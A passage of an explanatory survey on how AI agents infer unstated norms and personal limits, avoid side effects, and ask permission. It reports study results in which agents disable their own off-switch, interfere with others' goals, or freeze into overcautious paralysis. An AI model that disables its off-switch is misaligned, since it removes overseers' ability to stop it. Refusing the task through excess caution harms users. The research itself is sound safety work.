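$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu),\qquad \pi(a\mid h,s,\nu)\ \propto\ e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

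Here a stands for what the others did in state s after history h, and Q is the value of that action to someone who obeys ν. Violations have a low value under the rule, so each one is evidence against the rule. Suppose a newcomer is at first 5% confident that a rule exists and begins to obey it at 95%. The odds must grow 361-fold to reach that point. Nine acts of compliance are enough if each is twice as probable with the rule as without it. A violation that is ten times less probable with the rule than without it cancels the evidence from more than three of those acts.

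The test world had apple trees, a river whose pollution slowed the apples' regrowth, and a marked territory for each agent. Three experienced agents kept five rules, including a ban on entering another agent's territory where there were apples and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. The newcomer considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions. It gave only a 40% chance to the real rule that farmers must pay the cleaner, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed.

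The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, or about four of thirteen. One false rule forbade moving while the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so nobody had a chance to break the rule. Some other false rules overlapped with real ones, which the newcomer couldn't notice because it updated each rule separately.

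In another experiment, three learners started without any shared rules. Each tried out rules in proportion to how strongly it believed in them, and the others took this as evidence that the rules existed. Their beliefs gradually converged on a common set of rules, many of which served no purpose. A robot that joined such a group would learn customs that the group really follows, even though they protect nobody.

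### What a rebuke adds

An earlier method also counts sanctions, such as an angry shout. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues compare each possible rule with the hypothesis that there are no rules. If someone breaks a real rule, the chance of a sanction is

$$p_{\text{pun}}+(1-p_{\text{pun}})\,p_{\text{obs}}\,p_{\text{sanc}}$$

where p_obs is the chance that somebody notices, p_sanc the chance that they then react, and p_pun the chance of a rebuke for purely personal reasons. With their values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, this comes to 98%, against 1% if there is no rule. One rebuke therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 98, and one violation without a rebuke divides them by 50.

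In a test of the method on a network of 35 places, rules restricted which routes agents could take. After 20 observed journeys, in which violations were rare, 65% of the routes planned under the inferred rules obeyed the real rules, compared with 45% and 0% for two older methods. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) searches through rules that a grammar can generate, so nobody has to list every possible rule beforehand. It found the correct rule for a simulated robot arm that was clearing blocks.

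Language models seem to learn mostly from rebukes they receive themselves. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café or shop with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to finish new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when told the rule. The best human results for each rule averaged 88%.

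The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep away from members of another group. It saw others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself. An agent that learns from its own violations has already broken somebody's limit, and an absent holder isn't there to object.

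### An owner who is stricter than custom

Some limits exist because a whole group shares them. People in a queue mind being overtaken because everyone else is waiting too, so the custom is a good guide to what each of them minds. Other limits depend on private facts, such as glass in a box or a colleague's sick parent, which an agent can't infer from a population's habits.

Averaging can even remove the disagreement from the data. In a dataset of household objects, different people often accept different places for the same object. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) turns their answers into one consistent user by taking the most frequent choice for each object. This is a sensible way to build a test, but a robot that did the same in a real house would be serving a composite user rather than any of the people who live there.

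Suppose people in an office regularly move boxes in the corridor, and nobody minds except one owner, who keeps glass in hers and is away this week. A robot using Oldenburg and Tan's update lowers its belief in a rule against moving boxes each time it sees someone move one. After a few hundred moves, it is nearly certain that no such rule exists. That is correct for the office in general but not for her box, and more observations only make the robot more confident.

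If the robot once saw her rebuke a colleague, the method of Cranefield and colleagues helps only briefly. With their starting odds of one to two, and only the part of their update that concerns sanctions, the rebuke raises the probability of a general rule against moving boxes to 98%. Two unpunished moves of other people's boxes then lower it to 2%. The low probability is correct, because her rebuke expressed a personal limit and not a general rule. But the method can't represent personal limits, so it treats hers as noise.

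Tan and colleagues' robot keeps a list of permissions and bans for particular objects and checks it before acting. It can learn that it may handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil, but only if someone tells it about the pencil.

For an owner who has said nothing, the custom can be the starting estimate, which traces then adjust. Suppose 5% of owners in the office are strict, and 60% of strict owners put tape on their boxes, as do 3% of the others. A taped box then has a 51% chance of belonging to a strict owner, and an untaped one a 2% chance. Neither the custom nor the traces reveal the strict owners who don't use tape, and the robot harms them when it moves their boxes. If an owner is laxer than the custom, the robot's mistake only delays its principal by a detour.

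A few customs work even for strict owners, because they leave the decision to the owner. If the office rule is to leave other people's boxes alone unless their owners have agreed, the robot can follow it without knowing what any box contains.

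## Cautious defaults when a limit is unknown

An agent may have to act without demonstrations to learn from, a partner to watch or any useful traces. It then needs a cautious default, a rule for what to do when it doesn't know whether it may take an action. The strictest such rule is to change nothing without permission.

### Treating unknown features as locked

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) apply this rule to a robot in a house. The user wants the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The most direct route from the robot's corner crosses a clean carpet. The robot can also go through door d1, which is open, and then door d2, which is closed, but boxes b1 and b2 are in the way on that side. Box b3 and door d3 are not on any useful route.

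| Route, fastest first | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Through d1 and d2, moving b1 | b1 and d2 |
| Through d1 and d2, moving b2 | b2 and d2 |
| Through d1 and d2, around the boxes | d2 |

The user knows what is in the boxes, but the robot doesn't, and one of them might hold something fragile. An open door might let the cat out.

The robot describes the house as a list of features, such as the state of each door. Features the robot knows it may change are free, and those it knows it must not change are locked. The free features here are the robot's own position and the switch. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown, because the robot does not know whether it may change them. The strict default treats unknown features as locked.

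A linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum under linear conditions, then finds the best policy that is left. Its variables x(s, a) give the average number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less:

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}x(s',a')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\delta(s',s_0)\quad\text{for every } s'$$

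$$\text{and}\quad x(s,a)=0\quad\text{wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

T is the probability of moving to state s′, and δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The middle line makes the robot act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. The last line keeps it out of every state where, for example, the carpet is dirty.

The programme may yield no way to do the task. Every route in the table changes either the carpet or d2, and both are unknown. Suppose the robot can only wait where it is. The middle line then becomes x = γx + 1. If γ is 1, no number satisfies this equation, so the programme has no solution. If γ is 0.9, x is 10, and the solution is to wait forever. Either way the switch stays on, so the robot's caution leaves the user's task undone.

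Zhang, Durfee and Singh mainly deal with this paralysis by having the robot ask about a few features. The next section explains how to choose them. In their 2020 follow-up, as Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the robot also checks whether the task makes side effects unavoidable, and stops work if it does. A milder rule lets the robot change a feature as long as it restores that feature by the end, so it could open d2 and close it again. This works if nobody minds the door being open briefly, but the cat may get through in that time.

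Even the strict default protects only the features in the robot's model. If the model leaves out noise, the robot may wake a sleeping baby on its way to the switch without changing any feature in the model.

A similar rule for software agents that share files is to change only what their own task covers. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, prove that this rule prevents harmful changes if reviewers approve only safe changes and agents do no harm within their own tasks. However, the rule also prevents help that would have harmed nobody.

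### Penalties for what the agent can no longer reach

An agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it would have to break the eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want an agent that breaks eggs for an omelette but walks around a vase. They replace the prohibition with a penalty, so the agent's reward becomes

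$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is the baseline state that the agent compares with the result of its action, d measures how much the two differ, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state s in the set S of all states:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

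In its simplest form, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can ever get from x to y, and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. From the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two states, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so d is 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so the penalty is 1 in both cases. After breaking one vase, an agent using that measure has no reason to spare the other.

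Relative reachability gives an agent a reason not to break things, but the reason gets weaker with each thing it breaks. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and breaking the tenth adds 0.001, so if the vases have different owners, the owner of the last one broken gets very little protection. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but somebody would then have to find out which states people value.

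In one test, an agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move. Taking the shortest path meant pushing a box into a corner, where it would get stuck. The agent did this under the older measure, but with relative reachability it took a slightly longer path and pushed the box aside.

### The choice of baseline

An agent can compare the room with how it was at the start, or with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing. A third option, the stepwise baseline, is how the room would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each of these baselines can cause bad behaviour.

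| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The start | The agent takes a dish off a sushi belt before a customer can eat it |
| Having done nothing so far | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and puts it back to break |
| Having skipped the latest action | The agent leaves a door open, and the wind breaks a vase |

The sushi case is an example of interference, in which the agent prevents a change that someone else wants. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored, so the agent avoids a penalty by stopping the meal. In the second case, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in the tests of Krakovna and colleagues.

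The open door example comes from a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). A robot has to open the door to go to a shop, and it receives a penalty for doing so because the wind will knock over the vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing more. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the penalty, so the robot goes to the shop and leaves the door open.

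Doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. A car that stops steering on a winding road will crash, so an agent that compares its driving with a crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to choose it for that task. More generally, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that these baselines don't account for people's preferences.

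### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its own task. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards. For each one, Q(s, a) is the most the agent could go on to earn after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing for one step, the agent's reward becomes

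$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to arrange flowers in a vase, worth 8 points, and to tidy some boxes, worth 12. Breaking the vase loses 8 of the 20 points, a fraction of 0.4. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.27, so the agent will break the vase for a gain of 0.5 but not for 0.2.

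The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one small world five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. They propose that this works because most goals depend on some of the same things, so an action that makes the unknown correct goal harder to achieve usually does the same to random ones.

In five tests, the agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. A version of the agent that planned ahead with a perfect model passed all five. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch. An agent with the relative reachability penalty failed the off-switch and vase tests, partly because that penalty counts only losses of ability. Disabling the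 switch is a gain, since it lets the agent keep working. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, which can discourage the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

This method can cause paralysis too. In the tests, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The fraction was then 1, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that reward was negative, so the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

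In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically, raising it after each observed loss and lowering it after harmless steps. They prove that this keeps the long-run average loss at or below a chosen target. But the agent has to observe the losses. If the owner of a damaged box is away and nobody reports the damage, the weight falls and the agent becomes less cautious.

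### Saving room for future tasks

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do whatever people may ask of it next:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s),\qquad V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the agent has broken a vase, it can never complete a task that needs the vase, and the task therefore adds nothing to the reward.

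In this form, the reward again encourages the agent to take the customer's sushi. If a future task needs the dish and the agent could complete it in three steps, the task has a value of 0.99³ = 0.97 with γ at 0.99, but a value of zero once the customer has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far and is now in state s′. They use the number of steps that the slower of the two would need:

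$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

The second agent let the customer eat the dish, so it can never complete the task. The value is zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. In a world without chance events, provably no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing. Chance makes the comparison harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the agent would need to know what this visitor was about to do, and outside a simulator it usually can't.

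The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. A neural network estimated the values for the future-task rewards. The agent receives the reversibility reward for being able to return to the start.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase hit | Box stuck, one box | Boxes stuck, two boxes | Boxes stuck, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
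| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Exact calculation with the baseline reduced the first four figures to zero, but it ran out of memory with three boxes, so the network's errors are partly due to limited computing power. How the researchers set β is a more basic concern for anyone with a limit. They chose the highest value that still let the agent complete its task, so the penalty never made the agent give up the task, however strongly someone might have objected.

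All these penalties also depend on what the agent itself can still do. Suppose a robot moves the taped box in the corridor by a metre and could easily push it back. The simplest form of relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, even though the tape is marked "do not move". These methods protect well against irreversible damage, but much less well against a reversible act that somebody has good reason to forbid.

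### Counting other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, consider instead what the agent's actions do to others' prospects. In their basic model, the agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, and others then go about their own business. At its last step, the agent receives

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

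and at earlier steps only α₁r₁, its own weighted reward. Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward that someone else can expect from state s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count.

One test used a simulated workshop with a single key, which two agents needed to build a box. Both worked at the same time, so the considerate agent added the other's weighted reward to its own at every step. It gave its own reward a weight of 1.

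| Weight on the other agent | What the considerate agent did | Its reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the agent loses 1 point and saves the other agent from losing 90, so returning it is worthwhile if the agent weights the other's points at more than 1/90, or about 0.011, of its own. By waiting, the agent loses 8 more points and saves the other from losing 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if it weights the other's points more than its own. In a version where the agents worked one after the other, a high weight led the first agent to carry wood and a hammer to the workshop for the second, which could have fetched them with no greater loss of points.

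A high weight can also leave a third party worse off. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. With no weight on agent 2, agent 1 crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which protects agent 2's limit but forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

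The sum over V is an average, so it can hide a rare but serious objection. In the last section's office, an untaped box had a 2% chance of belonging to a strict owner. Suppose such an owner would lose 100 points if the robot moved the box, other owners would lose nothing, and the robot would lose 4 points by going around. The expected loss from moving the box is only 2 points, so with equal weights the robot moves it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that uses the worst V with any probability above zero. This variant counts the full 100-point loss, so the robot goes around. But if every action would upset some conceivable person, the variant can leave the robot unable to act, as the strict default did.

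Another variant penalizes the agent for making things worse than the starting state but gives no credit for improving on it. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, one after another. The first agent can leave the doll anywhere. If it uses the average, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it moves the doll to shorten the longest walk. If it uses the third variant, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make the walk longer for one of the others.

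Because the others' prospects count only when the agent finishes, an agent that expects to leave others badly off may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and the agent always has some way to finish.

The method needs a realistic set of value functions for the other parties, with a probability for each, although the agent doesn't have to know who those parties are or how many there are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining these through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave the problem open. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales. If the owner of the box rates a broken glass at −100 and a neighbour rates a flooded home at −50, the numbers alone don't show whose loss is greater. The method therefore works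 for a hidden limit only if someone has already guessed that the limit might exist and how much breaking it would matter.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) fills this gap by having the agent estimate how well it would do in the other party's place. In the paper's test, a robot and a cat could injure each other by colliding. The robot learned how bad a collision would be for itself, treated it as equally bad for the cat, and harmed the cat less often as its "selfishness" setting was lowered. It had to know where the cat was even when the cat was out of view. The method suits limits that most bodies share, such as not being hit, but fails when the two parties want different things. For example, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. Imagining itself in the place of the box's owner also wouldn't tell the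 robot about the glass inside, because the robot would bring only its own knowledge and rewards.

### When doing nothing also breaks a limit

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant learns not to move a box that traps a bystander, because moving it would never help the assistant's user. A side-effect penalty measured against doing nothing would not change this. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can turn out badly, but argue that such outcomes are not side effects of the agent's actions, because the agent didn't cause them. Their argument is reasonable for a robot passing through a building, but less so for one sent to prevent the harm.

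Suppose the switch in the house controls a pump that will flood a neighbour's cellar in ten minutes. Door d2 has jammed, so the robot can reach the switch only by crossing the carpet, whose owner wants it kept clean. Nobody has told the robot about either person's limit. Waiting would respect the carpet owner's limit but let the neighbour's cellar flood.

Under the strict default, the cellar floods whether the robot's model leaves it out or lists it as an unknown feature. In the first case, the robot waits. In the second, the linear programme has no solution because it forbids both a dirty carpet and a flooded cellar.

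Relative reachability covers four states here, since the carpet can be clean or dirty and the cellar dry or flooded. The robot can't clean the carpet or drain the cellar. At the start, it can reach all four states. If it crosses the carpet and turns off the pump, it can reach only the two with a dirty carpet. If it waits, it can reach only the two with a flooded cellar. Suppose turning off the pump is worth 1 point and the robot receives the penalty once, at the end.

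| Default | Crossing | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, cellar not in the model | Forbidden | Allowed | Waits |
| Strict, cellar unknown | Forbidden | Forbidden | No plan |
| Compared with the start, β = 5 | 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5 | −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 | Crosses |
| Compared with doing nothing, β = 3 | 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 | Crosses |
| Compared with doing nothing, β = 5 | 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25 | 0 | Waits |

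When the robot compares the results with the starting state, the two penalties are equal and it crosses at any β. But the same baseline led the other agent to take the customer's sushi, because a flood and a meal both count as departures from the starting state. When the robot compares the results with what would happen if it did nothing, the flood has no penalty, and a higher β, which sounds more cautious, makes the robot let the flood happen. If the penalty also counted gains in ability, as attainable utility preservation does, keeping the cellar dry would add to the penalty, and the robot would wait at any β above 2.

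A reward that counts other people's prospects handles the case well if the robot knows enough. Suppose the carpet's owner would lose 5 points and the neighbour 50, and both have a weight of 1. Crossing scores 1 − 5 = −4 and waiting scores −50, so the robot crosses. If the robot knows about the owner but not the neighbour, waiting scores 0, so the robot waits and the cellar floods again.

None of these defaults respects both limits. The strict default always leaves the neighbour with the loss. The others can shift it to the carpet's owner, depending on a weighting that neither person chose. The owner could also allow the robot to cross, and the robot has ten minutes to ask.

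## Choosing which question to ask

A robot with ten minutes to get permission can't ask about everything it might touch, and the person answering would soon lose patience. In the house from the last section, the robot doesn't know whether it may change each of seven features: the carpet, three boxes and three doors. Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what people want by asking them a few easy questions. Decision analysts and designers of recommender systems have long used it, and the same reasoning applies to a robot asking what it may change.

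Suppose door d2 works normally again and the routes have these values, which are illustrative.

| Route | Features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past the boxes, moving b1 | b1 and d2 | 8 |
| Past the boxes, moving b2 | b2 and d2 | 7 |
| Around the boxes | d2 | 4 |
| No permitted route | None | 0 |

A badly chosen question wastes a person's time and may leave the user with a slow route or no route at all. It doesn't put the carpet or the boxes at risk, because the robot treats unknown features as locked until someone gives permission.

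### Two standards for a good question

One standard is the expected value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do once it has heard the answer. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it in this way:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q)\,EU^{*}(b_r)\;-\;EU^{*}(b)$$

Here b is what the agent believes now, P(r | q) is the probability of answer r to question q, and b_r is what the agent will believe after that answer. EU* is the expected value of the best available choice under a given belief.

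Suppose experience in similar homes suggests a 10% chance that the robot is allowed to dirty the carpet and an 80% chance that it is allowed to open door d2. Without an answer, it has no permitted route. A question about the carpet is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and a question about the door is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the robot should ask about the door.

Another approach is to ask the question whose answer carries the most information. If there is an even chance that the robot is allowed to move box b3, the answer carries one bit, compared with 0.72 bits for d2 and 0.47 for the carpet. But no useful route goes near b3, so the answer would not help the robot reach the switch. Vendrov and colleagues raise this objection to information measures, but concede that they are often easier to compute.

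Calculating the expected value of information requires probabilities for what the person wants and for how they would answer. These probabilities usually come from dealings with other people. A company whose robots have worked in thousands of homes may have them, but a robot in an unfamiliar kind of building probably doesn't.

Minimax regret needs only a list of what might be true. For each option, the agent finds the case in which it would fall furthest short of the best alternative, and it picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. In Regan and Boutilier (2009), *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the options are policies and the uncertainty concerns the reward:

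$$\min_{f}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \max_{g}\ \left(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\right)$$

The vectors f and g each describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards that remain possible. The product r · f is the total reward of policy f if r is the true reward. If the result is 3, no other policy's total reward can exceed the chosen policy's by more than 3, whichever reward in 𝓡 is the true one.

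Regan and Boutilier used this calculation to choose yes-or-no questions about whether a given action in a given state is worth at least some amount. In one test, the program divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. Its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and it asked about only 12% of the combinations on average, compared with 68% when it planned for the worst possible reward instead. On small random problems, it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. An agent can therefore plan well while knowing little about what people want, as long as it asks about what affects its plan.

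The same idea works when the reward is known and only the limit is hidden. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that chooses questions to find the best permitted option. In a driving simulation, the method needed far fewer answers than the alternatives. The limits it learned also worked better in changed traffic than preferences written into the reward.

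### Why two boxes and two doors need different treatment

Before comparing questions, the robot can discard those whose answers could not affect which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues call a policy dominating if it is the best permitted policy under some combination of answers. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

The robot finds these policies by locking features step by step:

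1. With nothing locked, the best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route moves b1 and opens d2, so both of those are relevant.
3. With the carpet and b1 locked, the best route moves b2 and opens d2.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the best route goes around the boxes and opens d2.
5. With the carpet and d2 locked, there is no route.

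The other combinations of these four features add no new routes. For instance, locking b2 alone leaves the carpet route as the best. The robot therefore solves 5 planning problems instead of 16 for these four features or 128 for all seven.

Box b3 and door d3 never appear in the list. The robot would leave them alone even if it had permission to change them, so it has no reason to ask about them. The same is true of door d1, which is already open. Box b1 matters only if the robot may also open d2. The robot could save a question by asking about d2 first, and about the boxes only if the answer is yes.

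These results depend on the task. If the robot later has to fetch something from behind b3, it will need to ask about b3 after all.

### The question with the smallest maximum regret

Now suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features. Let C be the set of features that the user would in fact allow it to change. After asking about the features in Q, the robot may change only those in both Q and C, and u(Q, C) is the value of its best route. The maximum regret of a question is

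$$MR(Q)=\max_{Q',\,C}\ \big[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\big]$$

where Q′ is any other question about k features. The robot asks the question for which this number is smallest.

| Question | Worst case | Best rival question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | d2 allowed, carpet not | d2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| d2 | Carpet allowed, d2 not | Carpet | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Carpet and d2 | b1 and d2 allowed, carpet not | b1 and d2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
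| Carpet and b1 | b1 and d2 allowed, carpet not | b1 and d2 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| b1 and d2 | Only the carpet allowed | Carpet and any other | 10 − 0 = 10 |

If the robot asks about one feature, it should choose the carpet. A question about either box or about d2 has a maximum regret of 10. If it asks about two features, it should choose the carpet and d2. The two results of 4 are not comparable, because each compares a question only with others of the same size.

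The robot doesn't have to work out every row. Once it has found that in the worst case for "b1 and d2" the carpet is permitted, it can skip every other question that leaves out the carpet, because each does at least as badly.

With the probabilities above, the expected value of information favours asking about the door, while minimax regret favours asking about the carpet because the carpet route is worth most. Asking about the carpet will usually waste the robot's only question if the 10% is reliable, but if the 10% is a guess, minimax regret at least limits the loss from getting it wrong.

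Both calculations assume that the user can give permission for every feature. If b1 belongs to a lodger, the user's permission doesn't unlock it, and the robot has to ask the lodger about it. If the lodger is away, b1 stays locked. The best two-feature question for the user is still about the carpet and d2, but its maximum regret is now 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a grid of 36 squares with 10 randomly placed carpets. Each carpet was a separate feature, and crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing bare floor usually did. The left column and top row had no carpets, so the robot always had a safe route and asked questions only to find a better one. The method always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and it was much faster than checking every combination.

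A greedy method, which builds a question by repeatedly adding the features that most reduce regret, often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It did worse on larger questions, except when the robot could ask about nearly everything. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

The greedy method also did worse when the user might allow the robot to open a door only if it closed the door afterwards. The greedy robot used both parts of its question on door d2, asking whether it could open it and whether it could leave it open. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so the minimax-regret robot instead asked about the door and the carpet.

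In a larger building, the robot may have to approximate these calculations, which makes its questions worse. Its actions remain safe because it still changes only what it has permission to change.

### Asking until a safe route appears or none can exist

A robot with no safe route at the start may need to ask more than once. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has permission to change every feature that some route would change, or when it can prove that every route changes a locked feature. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely. The method requires a probability that each feature is free to change, and aims for the fewest questions on average.

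In the paper's small example, two routes share one unknown feature and have one more each. Both might need a hall door, followed by a left rug on one route and a right rug on the other. To prove that no route is safe, the robot needs a no for at least one feature on each route. To find a safe route, it needs a yes for at least one feature in each blocking set, which is a minimal group of features that would close every route if all of them were locked. Here the door is one blocking set, and the two rugs together are the other.

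Every answer makes progress towards one of these outcomes. A simple rule is to ask about the feature φ with the highest score

$$h(\varphi)=p_{\text{yes}}(\varphi)\,\frac{B(\varphi)}{B}+p_{\text{no}}(\varphi)\,\frac{R(\varphi)}{R}$$

where B is the number of blocking sets that still lack a yes, R is the number of routes that still lack a no, and B(φ) and R(φ) count those that include φ. If the chance of a yes is 50% for the door and 60% for each rug, the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75 and each rug scores 0.5. The robot asks about the door first, and a no settles the matter at once.

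| Chance of a yes: door, each rug | First question | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60% | Door | 1.7 |
| 50%, 60% | A rug | 2.24 |
| 90%, 10% | Door | 2.71 |
| 90%, 10% | A rug | 2.09 |

A simple rule is to pursue the route most likely to be safe and ask first about its most probable feature. In the upper case, a robot following this rule begins with a rug and asks, on average, half a question more than necessary. In the lower case, it chooses the door, by 0.55 to 0.5, even though there is only a 17% chance that any safe route exists. The robot would do better to ask about the rugs and try to prove that no safe route exists. A second rule corrects this by taking into account how likely each outcome is, but it requires more computation.

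On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the exact solution, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. With 40 carpets, the researchers couldn't compute the exact solution, so they compared the rules with a robot that knew all the answers beforehand and asked only the questions needed to confirm them. The second rule came closest to this robot. When most carpets were probably free, a simpler rule that looked only for a safe route also did well.

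### Permission, comparison, correction and demonstration

The questions so far have all been requests for permission. A robot can also ask a person to compare two runs, correct it as it works, or demonstrate the task.

| Form | What the person does | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Says yes or no to a change | Whether that change is allowed |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two runs | Which run is better, though both may break the limit |
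| Correction | Stops the robot and redirects it | Which action to replace, and with what |
| Demonstration | Does the task | One way that is allowed |

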